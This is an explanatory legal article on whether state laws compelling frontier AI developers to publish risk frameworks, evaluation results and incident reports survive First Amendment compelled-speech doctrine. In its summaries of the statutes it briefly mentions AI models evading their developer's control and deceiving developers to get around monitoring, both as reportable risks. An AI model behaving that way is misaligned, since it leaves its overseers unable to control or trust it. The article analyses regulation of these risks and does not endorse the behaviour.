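# Mandatory dangerous-capability reports for AI and the First Amendment's limits on compelled speech

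## What are dangerous-capability reports, and why does the First Amendment apply to them?

A dangerous-capability report is a developer's account of whether its artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help someone do, things that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. AI companies first published these reports voluntarily, but several US states now require them from the companies that build the most capable models, often called frontier models. According to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risk, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties.

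The US First Amendment forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech, and courts apply it to orders to speak as well as orders to stay silent. A developer can therefore challenge a required statement in court, and the outcome will depend heavily on which legal test the judge applies. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a frontier safety reporting law. The existing tests come from disputes over electricity advertising, a lawyer's newspaper ads and signs in pregnancy clinics, so both sides would have to argue by analogy.

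Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can carry out a cyberattack. Its staff build a copy of a company network, give the model a hacker's tools, and tell it to reach a protected server. The model succeeds in six of ten attempts. A state law then requires the developer to post the result on its website, where customers, competitors and reporters will read it. The developer would rather say nothing, which raises the question of what entitles the state to compel it to speak.

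### What the reports contain

The exercise with the copied network is a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do or help with something that could cause severe harm. A biology evaluation might ask the model expert-level questions about laboratory work, or compare how far novices get on a laboratory task with and without the model's help. The result is usually a number, which means little unless the reader knows how many attempts the testers allowed, which tools they supplied, and whether they had switched off the model's safeguards.

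Developers generally publish such results in a system card, also called a model card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its tests, results and safeguards. Earlier, the developer writes a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities it tests for, which thresholds matter and what it will do when a model reaches one. For instance, a developer might commit to putting certain protections in place before selling a model that can take over a defended network unaided.

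Some reports also include a catastrophic risk assessment, which is the developer's judgment of how likely and how severe large-scale harm from the model would be. A statement that "the risk of a large-scale attack is low" is an opinion based partly on measurements, such as "six successes in ten attempts", and partly on guesses about attackers, defenders and the developer's own safeguards. A mandatory report can contain both measurements and opinions, and the courts treat them differently.

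### Why a forced statement counts as regulated speech

In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that public schools could not force children to salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), it held that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the motto "Live Free or Die" on his license plate.

Those cases concerned belief, and few people now dispute them. The legal scholar Alan Chen observes in *Compelled Speech and the Regulatory State* that the Court has since used the same doctrine to stop government from forcing people to make even truthful, factual statements, and that this extension has produced some of the most hotly contested claims. Companies can invoke the doctrine too. In a 1986 case, the Court held that California could not make a private utility enclose a consumer group's material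 with its bills, because the order forced the utility to carry speech it disagreed with.

A state might try to avoid First Amendment scrutiny by arguing that its law regulates conduct rather than speech. If a court agrees, the law may face only rational basis review, which requires only that it be a rational way of addressing a problem. *Assessing Commercial Disclosure*, a Congressional Research Service report, cautions that the line between speech and conduct can be hard to draw and that the Supreme Court has not often used it to uphold a law against a First Amendment challenge. For AI reports, the argument would probably work only in part, because an order to run a cyberattack test seems to regulate conduct, but an order to publish the score regulates what the developer says.

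### The three tests and the cases behind them

A law is content-based if it targets speech because of what the speech communicates. A law that dictates a particular message is ordinarily content-based, since it changes what the speaker says. Courts presume content-based laws unconstitutional and apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The goal must be of the highest importance, and the law must fit it closely, without burdening speech that it could have left alone. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that laws rarely survive this test in practice. *The First Amendment in Therapy*, a Syracuse law review article, recounts that the Supreme Court repeated the presumption on March 31, 2026, in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a Colorado counselor's challenge to a state law on what she could say in talk therapy.

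Commercial speech gets less protection, and therefore gives the state more room. The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980). In December 1973, with fuel short, New York's utility regulator ordered electric companies to stop all advertising that promoted the use of electricity. The shortage eased, but in 1977 the regulator extended the ban as a conservation measure, and Central Hudson, a utility, sued. Justice Lewis Powell's majority opinion set out four conditions for judging a restriction on commercial speech:

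1. The speech must concern lawful activity and not be misleading. Speech that fails here has no protection, and the state may ban it.
2. The government's interest must be substantial.
3. The regulation must directly advance that interest.
4. The regulation must be no more extensive than necessary to serve it.

New York met the first three conditions. Conservation was clearly a substantial interest, and the ban advanced it directly, since the utility would hardly have fought the ban unless it expected advertising to raise sales. (The regulator also argued that advertising would make electricity rates less fair, but the Court found that link too speculative to meet the third condition.) The ban failed the fourth condition because it covered advertisements for heat pumps and other equipment that might not increase total energy use, and the regulator had not shown that a narrower rule would fail.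 Powell's opinion, which set out the intermediate test for commercial speech, suggested compelled disclosure as one milder alternative. New York could require the advertisements to include information about the efficiency and expense of the service.

Powell's opinion also described commercial speech both as expression related solely to the economic interests of speaker and audience and as speech "proposing a commercial transaction". Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed only with the result, thought the first description much too broad because it would cover an economist's dissertation on the money supply. An AI safety report does not propose a sale, so this ambiguity leaves its status open to argument. But the majority refused to give advertising full protection merely because it touched a public controversy, reasoning that many if not most products have some tie to the environment, energy,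 or health and safety.

The U.S. Supreme Court set out the most lenient test five years later, in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985). Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Columbus, ran an advertisement in 36 Ohio newspapers offering to represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. More than 200 people inquired, and he filed suits for 106 of them. He had promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees, but had not mentioned that they would still owe court costs. Ohio reprimanded him, partly for that omission and partly for including a drawing of the device and legal advice in the advertisement.

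The Court threw out the discipline for the drawing and the advice but upheld it for the omission. Justice Byron White reasoned that many readers do not know that lawyers distinguish "fees" from "costs", and would think they would owe nothing if they lost. He contrasted the case with *Barnette* because Ohio required only "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms on which a lawyer offered his services, and did not prescribe anyone's politics or faith. He considered an advertiser's interest in withholding a particular fact "minimal" because the law protects commercial speech mainly for its value to consumers.

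Under Zauderer review, as courts now state it, the required statement must be commercial speech, and it must be purely factual and uncontroversial. The requirement must be reasonably related to a government interest, which in 1985 was preventing deception, and it must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. White also made disclosure rules much easier for states to defend by writing that they do not fail merely because someone can think of a less restrictive alternative, or because they address only part of a problem. Justice William Brennan, who joined most of the opinion, objected to this leniency. He wanted disclosure rules held to *Central Hudson*'s standards, so that a state would have to show a substantial interest and require no more than was reasonably necessary.

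In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018), the U.S. Supreme Court revived some of what Brennan had asked for. A California law targeted crisis pregnancy centers, which offer services to pregnant women and generally try to dissuade them from abortion. Licensed clinics had to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, and give a telephone number. Unlicensed centers had to state, on site and in every advertisement, that California had not licensed them as medical facilities. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let both notices stand. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four.

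Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that Zauderer review did not apply to the licensed clinics' notice, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own and included abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". He also declined to recognize a separate, less protected category of "professional speech", which was the Ninth Circuit's ground for upholding the notice. He found that the notice would fail even intermediate scrutiny. California said it wanted to inform low-income women, but it had exempted most of the state's nearly 1,000 community clinics, and it could have run its own information campaign.

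The ruling on the unlicensed centers' notice is the more useful half of the case for anyone drafting a safety report law, because the notice failed even though the Court assumed that the lenient test applied. California had to prove that the notice was justified, but it pointed to no evidence that women mistook these centers for licensed clinics. Thomas required the harm to be "potentially real not purely hypothetical" and the disclosure to be no broader than reasonably necessary. The Court also faulted the state for dictating a fixed script and for requiring only a narrow set of speakers to display it. After *NIFLA*, drafters can no longer safely assume that a disclosure requirement will be upheld just because the disclosure is factual.

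Both sides of a future AI case could quote the opinion. A developer could stress that the U.S. Supreme Court described *Zauderer* as a rule about the terms on which services are available, and a cyberattack score is not a term of service. A state could cite Thomas's later statement that the Court did not question long-accepted health and safety warnings, or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. An evaluation result is at least information about a commercial product. In *Chiles*, its most recent decision on the subject, the Court again treated factual, noncontroversial disclosure in commercial speech as a recognized exception to its usual rules, though Colorado's law did not qualify for it.

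### The order in which a court asks the questions

The cases can be arranged as a short path, with the invented cyberattack score as the test case.

1. Is it speech? If the law regulates only conduct, the state will nearly always win. A duty to publish the score is a duty to speak, so the court goes on.
2. Is the speech commercial? If not, strict scrutiny applies and the state will probably lose. If the court sees the score as information that helps buyers compare products, it goes on.
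3. Is the statement purely factual and uncontroversial? If so, Zauderer review is available. If not, *Central Hudson* is the likely test. "Six in ten" has a better claim to be factual than "the risk is low".
4. Can the state justify the requirement under whichever test applies? That means a compelling interest and narrow tailoring under strict scrutiny, a substantial interest and a proportionate rule under *Central Hudson*, or a reasonable relation to a real problem without undue burden under *Zauderer*.

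Courts disagree about how the two commercial speech tests fit together, and Sokhansanj and Arnold distinguish several views. On a broad view, *Central Hudson* governs restrictions and *Zauderer* governs compelled disclosures, whatever legitimate interest the state is pursuing. Courts taking that view have applied *Zauderer* to warnings about cigarettes, sugar and cell phone radiation, to country-of-origin labels on meat, and to companies' explanations of share buybacks. Other courts treat *Zauderer* as an exception to *Central Hudson*, and a few apply *Central Hudson* first and don't reach *Zauderer* if the law survives. A minority of judges would limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that correct misleading advertising.

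The minority view, which limits *Zauderer* review to disclosures that prevent deception, would be the most damaging to AI safety reports. A state usually requires evaluation results to inform the public of what a model can do, not to correct misleading advertising, and the developer may never have advertised its model as safe. Under the minority view, even a factual and uncontroversial score could fail to qualify for *Zauderer*'s lenient test. A federal trial court reached a similar result in a 2026 challenge to California's law on AI training data. The judge suggested that the required disclosures might well be factual and uncontroversial, but applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the case was so far from *Zauderer*'s original setting.

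The tests could change. Congressional Digest's *Regulating Commercial Speech* (2026) seems right to place commercial disclosure rules in "an uneasy and shifting space" in First Amendment law. *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (Moreno, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the federal government whether to hear drugmakers' challenge to an Oregon law on drug pricing transparency. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* page, the drugmakers' petition is about whether a government reporting requirement gets intermediate scrutiny, and passes it, as long as it aims to correct gaps in what buyers know about a specific product. A decision would bear directly on safety reports that AI developers file with a state.

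### Why most of the rulings are provisional

Companies usually challenge a disclosure law before they have had to comply with it, often by seeking a preliminary injunction. This is a court order that blocks the law while the case continues, and a judge grants it partly on the basis of who is likely to win. In *NIFLA*, a preliminary-injunction case, the Court held that the clinics were likely to succeed, but a footnote left open the possibility that California might later gather enough evidence to justify the unlicensed notice. An injunction ruling on a safety-report law therefore doesn't settle whether the state will win the case.

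A facial challenge claims that a law is invalid in general, not just as applied to one company. In most fields, the challenger must show that the law has no valid applications or that it lacks a "plainly legitimate sweep". The test in free speech cases is easier to meet but still demanding. The challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial in number compared with its legitimate ones. That standard predates the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), but *Moody* made it much harder for challengers to avoid.

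The case concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could moderate posts and required them to explain removals to the affected users. Two appeals courts had reached opposite results. On the explanations, the Eleventh Circuit thought that accounting for "millions" of decisions a day would be unduly burdensome, while the Fifth Circuit thought the platforms need only "scale up" a complaints process they already ran. The Supreme Court vacated both rulings without choosing between them. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a court must determine everything a law covers, decide which applications violate the First Amendment, and weigh those against the rest. Neither appeals court had done this. Both had concentrated on products like Facebook's News Feed and had not considered how the laws applied to direct messages, email filters or online marketplaces. For the required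 explanations, a court must ask whether the disclosure unduly burdens expression for each covered service.

By analogy, a developer that challenges a frontier AI law on its face would have to address every disclosure the law requires, including the published framework, the test results, the risk assessment, and the incident reports to a state office. Showing that one compelled opinion is unconstitutional might not be enough if most of the required disclosures are dry and factual. The developer could instead challenge only the statement it objects to making. It would then not have to weigh that statement against the rest of the law, but a win would leave the law in force for other companies. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning about burden is no longer binding, but it would still be awkward for developers that already publish system cards voluntarily, because a state could say that it is asking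 them to do somewhat more of what they do now.

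## What do the state laws require developers to report?

The three state frontier laws require large developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risk, follow what they have written, and publish summaries of what they find. None of the laws requires a developer to run a particular test or publish a particular score. If a model reached the protected server in six of ten attempts, its developer might therefore be able to meet the requirement with a summary that leaves out the exact success rate.

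California enacted the first of these laws, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois followed with laws that use "the same core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A reader who understands California's law will therefore understand most of the other two.

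### Who has to report, and about what

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish anything about risk, but smaller ones must still publish basic facts about a model when they release it and report serious incidents to the state.

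The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
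- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

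Under these limits, a model that helps a human hacker who supervises every step seems to fall outside the cyberattack item, no matter how much damage follows. The exercise with the copied network is closer to what the statute covers because the model worked alone, but the developer would still have to judge whether such an attack could plausibly cause a billion dollars of damage.

Nearly every duty to report on risk depends on this definition. A developer must organize its public documents around the state's concept even if it believes that talk of models escaping control is science fiction, or that 50 deaths is an arbitrary line. A company challenging the law would probably emphasize this requirement.

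### What a developer must publish

A large developer must publish a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework", on its website. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters. These include how it sets the thresholds at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk and tests models against them, how it uses outside assessors, which protections it applies based on the results, and how it reviews those protections before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The company must also describe how it draws on recognized standards, updates the framework, protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, responds to incidents, makes sure staff follow the rules, and manages risks from its own internal use of models.

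The state chose those ten headings, but the developer supplies nearly everything under them. SB 53 does not set the thresholds or specify the tests for measuring them. It also leaves the use of outside assessors to the developer. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls that item "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". Once the developer has published the framework, however, it must comply with it, including the commitments it made voluntarily. It must also review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and a justification for the change.

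Developers must issue a separate transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Every frontier developer must list its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Much of this resembles the information on a product page.

Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their frameworks. A developer can put all of this in a system card, and many readers will see no difference from the cards companies already published. The duty applies only when the developer makes the model available to a third party for use, so a model kept inside the company requires no public report.

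The invented developer could summarize its cyberattack test by writing that the model succeeded in six of ten attempts. It could instead write that the model "remained below our threshold for autonomous attacks", a conclusion that depends on a threshold the company set for itself. The statute requires a summary of the results but does not specify how detailed it must be, so on its face it seems to permit either sentence. A court would then have to decide whether the law compels measurements or conclusions, and the answer could differ from one system card to the next.

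### What goes only to the state

California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. The public does not see these summaries. The office must provide a confidential way to submit them and limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

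All frontier developers, large or small, must also report critical safety incidents. SB 53 recognizes four kinds:

1. someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorization, and death or bodily injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

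The threshold for reporting is high. Under this list, a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless someone was hurt. Only the fourth kind covers a warning sign before any harm, and even then the developer has to judge whether the episode shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

A developer must report an incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

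Both kinds of filing are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request. The office or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 1, 2027, the office must also produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. It is contested whether the First Amendment analysis changes when a statement goes to an agency instead of the public.

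### False statements, redactions and penalties

SB 53 forbids any frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban appears to cover interviews and blog posts, since it is not limited to the required documents. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, which should protect an honest forecast that turns out to be wrong.

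The ban makes the reporting duties harder to avoid. A large developer that thinks its model is dangerous must still summarize its assessments, and it cannot safely publish a reassuring summary that it does not believe. It can, however, keep the summary brief or vague.

Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The invented developer might remove a description of the technique its model used to reach the server. It would then have to describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The state would probably cite this rule as evidence that the law is not unduly burdensome, although the rule also compels developers to explain their redactions.

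A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or file a required document, fails to report an incident as required, breaks the rule on false statements, or departs from its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers have duties but face no fine under it. A smaller company might therefore struggle to persuade a court that it faces a real threat of enforcement.

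### What New York and Illinois change

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment brought the act closer to California's law, partly by defining large developers by revenue instead of computing power. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

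The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definitions and most of its duties almost word for word. Its main differences are these:

- **Incident reports.** A developer has 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has.
- **Registration.** A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives its names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the developer must renew it at least every two years. It must also pay a share of the cost of running the law.
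- **Penalties.** The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.
- **New duties by regulation.** The responsible office, part of the Department of Financial Services, may consider further reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would help safety and transparency.

California's list of required statements is in the statute, but New York's could grow through regulation. This difference could matter most in court, because a regulation that required a specific score would raise more serious First Amendment questions than a law that lets developers summarize tests they chose themselves. New York's act also requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each subject, a phrase that California's statute lacks. This wording gives New York a basis for rejecting a framework that is too thin, although the act doesn't say how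 much detail is enough.

EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17 and that registration for large developers had opened.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. The act goes beyond the California and New York laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit and framework duties begin on January 1, 2028. Its deadline for incident reports and its penalties match New York's, and large developers must renew their disclosure statements annually.

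The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act, subject to security rules that may include reading documents only on the company's premises. The auditor writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it fell short and why, and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

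The audit covers the developer's conduct, not the model's capabilities, so an auditor could find full compliance at a company whose model is very dangerous. The audit requirement may still be the duty in the three laws most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because the developer must publish someone else's evaluation of it, including any criticism. A developer could compare itself to the California utility in a 1986 case, where the Supreme Court ruled that the utility did not have to enclose a consumer group's material with its bills. The comparison is imperfect because the utility did not choose the consumer group, while a developer chooses its auditor, and because the auditor's report concerns the developer's own compliance with the law.

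Illinois also requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. The Senate-engrossed version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, says this is to help people verify claims about models. It exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' notes held by the state from public-records requests. Only its framework and audit duties start in 2028, so in 2027 Illinois would require summaries of assessments made under a framework that it did not yet require. This should cause little practical trouble because large developers will already have a framework for California.

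### The duties side by side

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts rather than judgments, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of contested issues. The table sorts the duties with that advice in mind. A "method" is an account of how a developer tests or makes decisions, and a "plan" is what it says it will do. The statutes do not use these labels, so the classifications are interpretations, and a court might classify some duties differently.

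| Required statement | Who receives it | Fact, method, plan or judgment | Who chose its content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (Illinois from 2028) | Public | Method and plan | State chose ten subjects; developer writes the substance |
| Reason for changing the framework | Public | Judgment | Developer |
| Basic information at release | Public | Mostly fact | State chose the items |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments and results | Public | Fact, method and judgment | State defined the risk; developer chooses tests, thresholds and wording |
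| Outside evaluators' role | Public | Fact | State chose the subject |
| Other steps taken under the framework | Public | Fact | Developer's own framework determines the steps |
| Explanation of redactions | Public | Fact and judgment | Developer |
| Summary of risk from internal use | State agency, in confidence | Mostly judgment | State defined the risk; developer chooses the assessment |
| Critical safety incident report | State authorities, exempt from public-records requests | Fact, plus a judgment that the event qualifies | State chose the items |
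| Disclosure statement (New York and Illinois) | State agency, which publishes a list of filers | Fact | State |
| Audit report (Illinois from 2028) | Public, state agency and attorney general | Fact and judgment | State chose the subjects; auditor writes the findings |

The most factual statements, such as release dates and owners' names, reveal little about danger. More revealing statements, most clearly the summary of catastrophic risk assessments, tend to mix measurement with opinion.

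None of the laws prescribes the wording of developers' reports, whereas California wrote the notice that pregnancy clinics had to post in *NIFLA*. This difference probably helps the states, but it does not settle the First Amendment question, because a company forced to give its own opinion on a subject the state has chosen is still being compelled to speak.

### Federal legislation and lawsuits

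Congress has not passed a comparable law. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would set national standards for model cards, risk frameworks, audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's requirements vary with a developer's size, but it would require at least some developers nationwide to undergo independent audits, which only Illinois among the three states requires. Its sponsors say uniform standards would avoid a patchwork of state regulations.

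As of early December 2026, news and web searches had found no First Amendment suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, though they may have missed a recent filing. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, may be the company most likely to bring one. It is already challenging California's separate law on AI training data, AB 2013, and IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) notes that the company sued over Colorado's AI Act on April 9, 2026. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company in the training-data case could threaten all three frontier laws, even though none of them is at issue in that case.

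All three laws are severable, meaning that if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force. If a developer sued, a court could therefore block the public risk summaries and leave the incident reports in place, or strike down Illinois's audit report and keep the framework.

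## Is a safety report commercial speech?

A state defending a safety report law will want the court to treat the reports as commercial speech, because the law would then face intermediate scrutiny at most. Outside commercial speech, a content-based mandate like this one ordinarily faces strict scrutiny. In the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, the state more or less has to show that an easier test applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the judge in the AI training-data case treated strict scrutiny as the circuit's starting point for direct disclosure requirements.

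No court has ruled on a frontier safety law, so the nearest guides are two Ninth Circuit decisions from August and September 2024, one about online risks to children and the other about how social media companies moderate posts. California lost the important part of both cases. The same three judges heard them on the same day, so the rulings may reflect one panel's thinking more than the whole circuit's. Later Ninth Circuit panels still generally have to follow them, but federal courts in New York and Illinois do not.

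### The definition and the Bolger factors

Courts start from a narrow definition of commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a transaction, but they don't apply it literally. A literal reading would exclude almost every safety report. The Ninth Circuit has also counted individual sales pitches, contract negotiations and retail product warnings as commercial speech, because they communicate the terms of an actual or potential transaction.

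The Supreme Court set out three factors for close cases in *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products Corp.* (1983), which concerned a condom maker's mailings, some of which discussed venereal disease. A court asks whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive. Together, the three factors strongly support treating the speech as commercial, but the Court did not require all of them.

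The product factor is the strongest argument for treating a system card as commercial speech, since the card names one model and describes tests of it. The argument is weaker for a safety framework, which sets out a company's policy for all its frontier models, including some that it hasn't built. The advertising factor gives little support for treating a system card as commercial speech. Few people would call a table of bioweapons test results an advertisement, even though the card may appear on launch day beside the marketing and parts of it may promote the model.

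Economic motive could count for or against treating a safety report as commercial speech. A developer that publishes a card voluntarily presumably hopes to reassure customers, but it has a commercial reason to withhold an embarrassing result that the state makes it publish. In both 2024 cases, the Ninth Circuit asked whether companies had an economic reason to produce the content that the state required. An unflattering report would probably fail that version of the test.

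### *X Corp. v. Bonta*: reports on hate speech and misinformation

California's AB 587, enacted in September 2022, required social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million to post their terms of service and send the state attorney general a report twice a year. Some of the report's contents were routine, such as the current terms, how automated systems and human reviewers enforced them, and how the company responded to users' complaints.

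The rest concerned six kinds of content the legislature had chosen: hateful or racist speech, extremist or radicalizing material, false information, harassment, foreign political interference and, after an amendment, the distribution of controlled substances. A company had to state whether its terms defined each category, give any definitions, and describe any policies for dealing with it. It also had to report how many posts it had flagged and acted on in each category, how often people had viewed and shared them, and how often users had appealed. A company that omitted or misrepresented required information could owe up to $15,000 per violation per day.

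X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, sued in September 2023. The trial judge, William Shubb, refused to block the law. He conceded that the reports did not easily fit the traditional definition of commercial speech, but applied Zauderer review anyway, following the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits' treatment of the Texas and Florida platform laws. He considered the reports factual and uncontroversial because a company only had to identify its existing policies.

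The Ninth Circuit reversed on September 4, 2024. Judge Milan Smith (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, concluded that the reports on the six categories were not commercial speech. They did not propose a transaction, they were not advertisements, and the companies had no economic motive for their content. Unlike a product warning, they also did more than communicate the terms of a transaction, because they conveyed whether the company believed that certain speech should be defined and banned. Smith accepted that a platform's existing terms and moderation policies might be commercial speech, but he thought its opinions about those policies and its reasons for them were different in kind. Whether a platform treats posts about election fraud as misinformation is a sensitive political judgment rather than a commercial one, even if the company has written it into a policy.

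California had defended AB 587 as a transparency measure about a product. Smith answered with a question, "transparency into what?"

He also rejected the idea that speech becomes commercial whenever customers might use it to choose a service. He imagined a law that made a social media company disclose its managers' political affiliations. Some customers would care, but he thought the law could not qualify for the easier tests. This example poses a problem for the most natural defense of AI safety reports, which is that buyers want to know what a model can do.

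The number of posts a company removed is a plain fact, but the ruling covered these counts as well as the definitions because companies had to sort the posts into contested categories. A cyberattack score could face the same problem if a court decided that the state's concept of catastrophic risk was itself a contested position.

California's AB 587 let a company have no policy on hate speech, but Smith called that fact immaterial, or at least not decisive. A state defending a frontier AI law would probably stress that developers choose their own tests and thresholds, but Smith's reasoning suggests that this freedom won't by itself make the reports commercial speech.

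Once strict scrutiny applied, the state did not argue that the law could pass. Smith mentioned milder options, such as requiring a company to disclose whether it moderates a category without having to define it, or to publish a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals. He declined to say whether such laws would be constitutional. The panel also did not rule on the duties to file the terms of service and describe their enforcement in general, which did not single out particular kinds of content.

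In February 2025, California then agreed to a declaration that the disputed provisions violated the First Amendment, both on their face and as applied to X, and agreed to pay almost $350,000 in legal fees, according to Courthouse News' *X Corp., California reach agreement in free speech case* (2025). The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reports that a final judgment in March permanently barred the state from enforcing the provisions.

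X dropped its challenge to the rest of the law, so companies must still post their terms, file them with the state and describe their moderation practices in detail. In *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, the law professor Eric Goldman argues that the duty to describe moderation practices is also unconstitutional. He expects most services to meet the posting duty with "vague and unhelpful generalities". The same could easily happen under the frontier AI laws, because they leave much of the detail to the developer.

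### *NetChoice v. Bonta*: reports on risks to children

The earlier ruling, from August 16, 2024, concerned a law that looks more like a frontier safety statute. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, also from 2022, required businesses to write a Data Protection Impact Assessment for each online service, product or feature that children were likely to use. The business had to consider eight questions, including whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content", whether its algorithms could harm them, and whether it collected sensitive personal information. It also had to document any risk of "material detriment" and write a timed plan to reduce or eliminate that risk before children got access. The attorney general could demand copies, which stayed confidential. Penalties were up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional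 one.

The law is structured much like SB 53. Under both, a company assesses a risk the state has defined, writes down its findings, and explains what it will do about the risk.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, challenged the law before it took effect, and Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked all of it in September 2023. On appeal, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024) upheld her decision on the assessments. California had argued that a company could estimate the risk of exposure to harmful material without giving an opinion on what was harmful. Smith thought this impossible. A student who researches eating disorders for a school project may see more material on the subject, and a company can't tell whether that is a risk until it decides which material about eating disorders harms children.

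Smith found that the assessments appeared to meet none of the *Bolger* factors. They were not advertisements, they went beyond the company's products to "highly controversial issues of public concern", and companies had no clear economic motive to write them. In his view, the duty to reduce the risk added to the constitutional problem by turning companies into censors for the state. Confidentiality did not take the reports outside the First Amendment, although he allowed that it might lighten the burden.

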